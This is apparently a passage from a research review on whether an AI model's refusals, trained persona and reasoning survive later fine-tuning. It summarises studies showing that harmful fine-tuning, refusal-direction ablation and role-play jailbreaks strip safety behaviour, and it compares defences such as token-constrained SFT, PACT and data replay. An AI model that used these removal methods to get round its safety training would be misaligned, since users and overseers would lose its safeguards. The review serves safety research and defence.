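The prediction assumes that later training acts on whatever produces the behaviour, and that a small change there is enough to end it. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) comes close to this reasoning when it summarises the earlier work on wrappers, describing them as usually concentrated in a small part of the network and easy to remove with more fine-tuning.

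Unrelated training may not meet the first assumption. Suppose refusal depends on one direction out of 4,096, and a later update spreads evenly over all of them. Then only 1/4,096 of the update's squared size, or about 0.02%, lies along the refusal direction. Real updates are less even, so the true share depends on the training data.

A behaviour can also disappear while its original mechanism stays intact. Freezing two-thirds of Llama 2's weights did not preserve its refusals during further fine-tuning, probably because the training bypassed the frozen weights. In Nadaf's study, persona traits re-formed after weight edits. If training can bypass a mechanism, making that mechanism larger may not protect the behaviour.

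### Harmful fine-tuning and the first tokens

The best-known evidence for the prediction comes from a 2024 study in which Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a small set of harmful requests with harmful answers. The model's rate of harmful answers on a separate benchmark rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model had assigned the lowest probability to the first few tokens of the training answers, so those tokens produced the largest gradients, and its predictions changed most at those positions.

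This shows that refusal is fragile when training targets it directly. It is weaker evidence that refusal is fragile because it is thin, since SFT pushes hardest on unlikely tokens whatever the subject. The fine-tuned model was also more harmful than the base model, whose rate was 68.6%, so the training apparently taught it to comply as well as undoing its safety training.

Fine-tuning on harmless data damaged safety training less than harmful data did, and the damage varied between models. Training on dialogue summaries raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4% in Llama, but only from 1.8% to 2.0% in Gemma. Qi and colleagues had taught one version of Llama to refuse partway through a harmful answer, and it stayed safer than the original model after harmless training. Harmful training could still undo its safety training, although in several cases the damage was smaller than in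 the original.

### Protecting the early tokens

If the first few tokens are so important, limiting how much they change should protect refusal. Qi and colleagues tested this with a modified form of SFT. For each token in the training text, let *r* be its current probability divided by its probability under the original model. The new objective multiplies the usual training push on that token by:

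*w* = 2 / (1 + *r*<sup>β</sup>)

At the start *r* is 1, so *w* is 1 and training proceeds as usual. *w* then falls as the token becomes more likely, and β controls how fast. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token's probability has grown tenfold, *w* is about 0.02 with a β of 2, but 0.89 with a β of 0.1. The model can therefore keep learning the later part of an answer after its opening has almost stopped changing.

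The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The task score is accuracy for mathematics and word overlap with a reference answer for the other two tasks.

| Later training | Harmful answers, ordinary SFT | Harmful answers, modified SFT | Task score, ordinary SFT | Task score, modified SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Posing as an obedient agent | 79.5% | 8.1% | – | – |
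| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

This is better evidence for the role of early tokens than the divergence curves are, because restricting mainly the first five tokens prevented most of the damage. But the method restricts the later training itself, so it helps only if the person doing that training uses it. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can require it, but someone who has downloaded the weights can use ordinary SFT instead.

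*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* protects particular tokens throughout the answer, choosing the 50 whose probability safety training had raised most, including "cannot" and "but". Boosting these tokens in Qwen2.5-7B cut the success rate of harmful requests from 33.5% to 0.5%, while boosting random tokens had almost no effect. Blocking the 50 tokens raised the rate only to 41.5%, so the model could usually stay safe without them.

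The paper's method, PACT, keeps the probabilities of these tokens close to those of the original model during later training. The experiments used 5,000 training examples, 10% of them harmful. The table shows how often the resulting models complied with harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark.

| Model and task | Ordinary SFT | Qi and colleagues' objective | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 94.5% | 80.0% | 29.5% |
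| Qwen2.5-7B, news topics | 95.0% | 45.5% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 87.0% | 78.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 86.0% | 42.5% | 14.5% |

The older objective did much worse here than in its original tests, and lowered Qwen's mathematics accuracy to 56%, compared with 82% for ordinary SFT. The models, data and training settings all differed from those in the original tests, so the objective may need adjusting for each new case.

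PACT gained more from changing the predictions the model had to match than from choosing a few tokens to constrain. On the news task, constraining the whole vocabulary left 73.0% of harmful requests successful, and constraining only the 50 tokens left 69.0%. Giving more weight to the most important of the 50 lowered this to 51.5%, and changing the predictions to match lowered it to 10.5%. For that last change, PACT mixes in the original model's predictions for the same answer when the user's request is hidden, because a harmful request can weaken the signal to refuse.

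### The training objective and the amount of data

When the later data is harmless, the result may depend on the training objective. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six objectives on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity. They included SFT, DPO, SFT with a KL penalty for drifting from the original model, and ORPO, which combines SFT with a preference for one answer over another. They also included inoculation prompting, in which some training prompts explicitly ask for bad behaviour so that the model learns to connect the behaviour with the request.

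The models were about equally vulnerable to jailbreaks after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, but differences appeared from about 200,000 tokens. Models trained with SFT and DPO became vulnerable fastest to a well-known role-play jailbreak. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics, jailbreaks succeeded 8.7% of the time against the ORPO version of Llama 3.1 8B and 9.3% against the inoculated version.

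The ranking is less clear when we average over all the jailbreaks and training lengths. For mathematics, the average success rate was 6.8% with ORPO, 8.5% with SFT and 11.5% with the KL penalty, although the paper counts the KL penalty among the protective methods. For law and cybersecurity, the six averages were within about a percentage point of one another. The training data also differed somewhat between methods, because DPO and ORPO added unsafe answers as rejected examples.

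Vennemeyer and colleagues measured persona drift with questionnaires about narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. After 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, models trained with SFT, DPO or inoculation prompting endorsed these traits more often. ORPO and the KL penalty produced no statistically significant increase. Inoculation prompting limited jailbreaks but didn't prevent persona drift, so a model's refusals and its character don't necessarily weaken together. However, questionnaires only roughly measure how a model behaves.

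How well refusal training survives may also depend on the method used to teach refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three methods in three models and found that the method affected how the models computed refusals. No method avoided reliance on a few fragile components while also preserving general ability and leaving refusals correctable with small edits. Refusals that are harder to remove may also be harder to correct when they are wrong.

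### Comparing models at equal task performance

In *Objective Matters*, the ORPO model learned the task less well than the inoculated model, with mathematics accuracy of 60.0% versus 73.5% at 800,000 tokens. A method that changes a model less might preserve its safety simply because the model learns less of the task.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* argues that researchers should set a goal for task performance before comparing safety. It trained four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on harmless data for five epochs (full passes through the data). Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two epochs and then less common. By the last epoch, when task accuracy was usually highest, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, and only the smallest model had become less safe on average. A researcher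 who stopped after one epoch could therefore report a loss of safety that would mostly disappear by the time the model was ready to use.

Fine-tuning sometimes makes a model's replies less coherent, and safety evaluations can misclassify this as a loss of safety. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and an automatic judge labelled many of these replies unsafe.

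### Values and refusals learned during pretraining

A behaviour might last longer if the model learns it earlier. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* with 3-billion-parameter models pretrained on 500 billion tokens. They added short first-person reflections to about 10% of the documents. In each reflection, the intended assistant commented on the text in light of a written constitution.

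One model was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, another only in the final phase, and a third in both. Two control models were trained on none, and one of these also learned nothing from the harmful documents. All five then had the same post-training. The early and late models learned from the same tokens, so a difference between them can't be due to the amount of training material.

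The two models trained on reflections from the start followed the constitution more closely and chose fewer risky options in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. Reflections introduced late had little effect on either behavior, but they protected against jailbreaks at least as well as early ones.

Minder and colleagues then trained all the models on 60,000 chemistry examples. Scores for values fell in every model, but the models that had seen reflections from the start still scored higher than the others. They were no better at refusing harmful requests. Direct harmful requests had succeeded about 2% of the time before this training, and afterward they succeeded 20% to 60% of the time, depending on the model. Including 3,000 safety examples from the earlier post-training brought the rate back to about 2% in every model, and the scores for values mostly recovered.

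The researchers also removed the refusal direction from the models' activations and, separately, changed the marker that introduces the assistant's reply. Both changes severely weakened refusals in all the models, but those with early reflections still did better on values than the ordinary ones. In another test, they removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with early reflections still cited the articles whose examples had been removed, at 21% of its usual rate on average, whereas the ordinary model never did.

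This is the closest available comparison of a persona and refusal in the same models, and the persona lasted better. But a model that still scores higher after further training hasn't necessarily lost less. If one model's score falls from 80 to 60 and another's from 60 to 40, the first still leads although both have lost 20 points. The value scores also came from the probabilities of fixed options, while the jailbreak scores came from written answers. After the chemistry training, the models could no longer answer with a single letter, so the researchers changed how they scored values. They did not test whether the values survive reinforcement learning.

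Introducing safety material earlier in pretraining does not always make a model safer after further fine-tuning. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared models that received safety material from the beginning of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60%, or not at all. After post-training and fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics, the model that started at 20% was the safest under ordinary sampling. Starting at the beginning worked best with a decoding method that drops continuations likely to be harmful. Minder and colleagues cite this study as evidence that earlier interventions make models more robust, but only some of its results support that claim.

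Sam and colleagues found that the timing of safety material in pretraining affected refusals after later training, whereas Minder and colleagues found no clear protection. One possible reason is that the material in the first study included refusals, while the reflections in the second mostly expressed values. The later training also differed, with mathematics in one study and chemistry in the other.

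Early exposure also helps knowledge last. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, mixed different amounts of text about music into the pretraining of 135-million-parameter models, then trained each model on music until it stopped improving. At that point, the models predicted music texts about equally well. After further training on chemistry, the models with more early exposure had forgotten less about music.

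This held even when every model saw the same total amount of music text, although models that saw more of it early were worse at predicting music text when the chemistry training began. Feng and colleagues found similar benefits for instruction following and in a 1-billion-parameter model. They measured only how well the models predicted text, not refusals or personas.

### Reasoning can disappear too

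Later training can also stop a model from using its reasoning ability. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four reasoning models on chemistry questions whose answers had no reasoning section. The models quickly became less likely to write out their reasoning before answering. In several tests, accuracy remained high on the answers that still included reasoning, though these may have been the easier questions. Excluding the missing section from the training error, so that the model was not rewarded for skipping it, preserved much of the reasoning.

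*Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) found that how well training survives further fine-tuning can depend on whether the model saw the same text repeatedly. Sheikh trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. A "drilled" copy saw 579 solutions about eight times each, and another copy saw 4,480 solutions once each. A third saw the drilled copy's problems just as often, but with a new solution nearly every time. Sheikh then trained all three further on material unrelated to mathematics. The table shows their accuracy on held-out problems, with every answer forced to begin with reasoning.

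| Reasoning training | Before later training | After one epoch of instructions | After 20 harsher updates on instructions | After 20 harsher updates on bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same solutions repeated | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| Different solutions, seen once | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Repeated problems, new solutions | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |
| More predictable solutions, seen once | 93.1% | Not tested | 95.0% | 92.4% |

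The last row is evidence against the idea that the size of a change determines how long it lasts. Sheikh measured how much less probability each copy assigned to the base model's own solutions. By this measure, training on more predictable solutions changed the model three-quarters as much as drilling did, yet it was not fragile. Fragility could still begin at a threshold between the two. Drilling also caused damage in repeat runs and in other models, but the amount varied. In the harsher instruction test, the extra loss ranged from 13 to 61 points across the sets of drilled problems.

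The drilled model still had its ability to reason, although its accuracy had fallen. Five updates on 160 new solutions restored almost all the accuracy, and so did 20 updates on examples that showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics. This fits the wrapper account, in which an old ability remains underneath later training. The base model could already solve 94.7% of the problems, so the experiment mostly shows what happens to an ability from pretraining.

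A new skill was less durable. Sheikh taught copies of the base model to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7 within a limited number of tokens, which the base model could do only 0.2% of the time. Training on different examples raised the success rate to 66.3%, and drilling raised it to 37.9%. The harsher instruction training wiped out the skill in both copies and in another trained with new solutions. This is limited evidence about new skills in general because it comes from a single artificial task.

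Forcing the models to reason also makes the mathematics results look better than they would in ordinary use. When the models could answer freely after the harsher instruction training, every one that Sheikh checked, including the base model with no earlier reasoning training, no longer reasoned before answering and solved about a third of the problems or fewer. Tests of refusal usually give the model no similar help. A model that has stopped refusing might well continue a refusal, as base models do, if its answer were started for it with "I cannot". Comparing forced reasoning with unforced refusal would therefore make refusal look more fragile than it is.

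### No ranking of the three on equal terms

No published study appears to rank refusal, a trained persona and a capability by how well they survive the same later training. *Objective Matters* measures jailbreaks, persona and task performance, but its tasks are the ones the later training teaches. Minder and colleagues compare values with refusal, and Sheikh and Twist and colleagues test only reasoning.

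A common scale could measure how much of the original improvement remains:

share retained = (score after later training − score before the behaviour was trained) / (score at the end of its own training − score before the behaviour was trained)

A value of 1 means the behaviour survived in full, and 0 means the model has returned to its original behaviour. The base-7 skill scores about 0 after the harsher instruction training. Refusal in Llama-2-7B-Chat scores roughly −0.3 after six harmful updates, because the model became more harmful than its base version. The scale doesn't work for Sheikh's main mathematics experiment, because the reasoning training had hardly changed accuracy to begin with.

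These figures still don't show whether refusal or multiplication better survives further fine-tuning, because one model was later trained on harmful answers and the other on ordinary instructions. A fair comparison would give both models the same later training and test each behaviour with and without a helpful opening supplied.

Replaying a little of the original training data helped preserve both refusal and reasoning. In Sheikh's milder instruction training, the drilled model's extra loss fell from 13.1 points to 1.1 when old solutions made up 6.25% of each batch. Similarly, 5% safety data restored refusals in the chemistry experiment. Like the early-token objective, replay depends on the cooperation of whoever trains the model next, who also needs the original data or something close to it.
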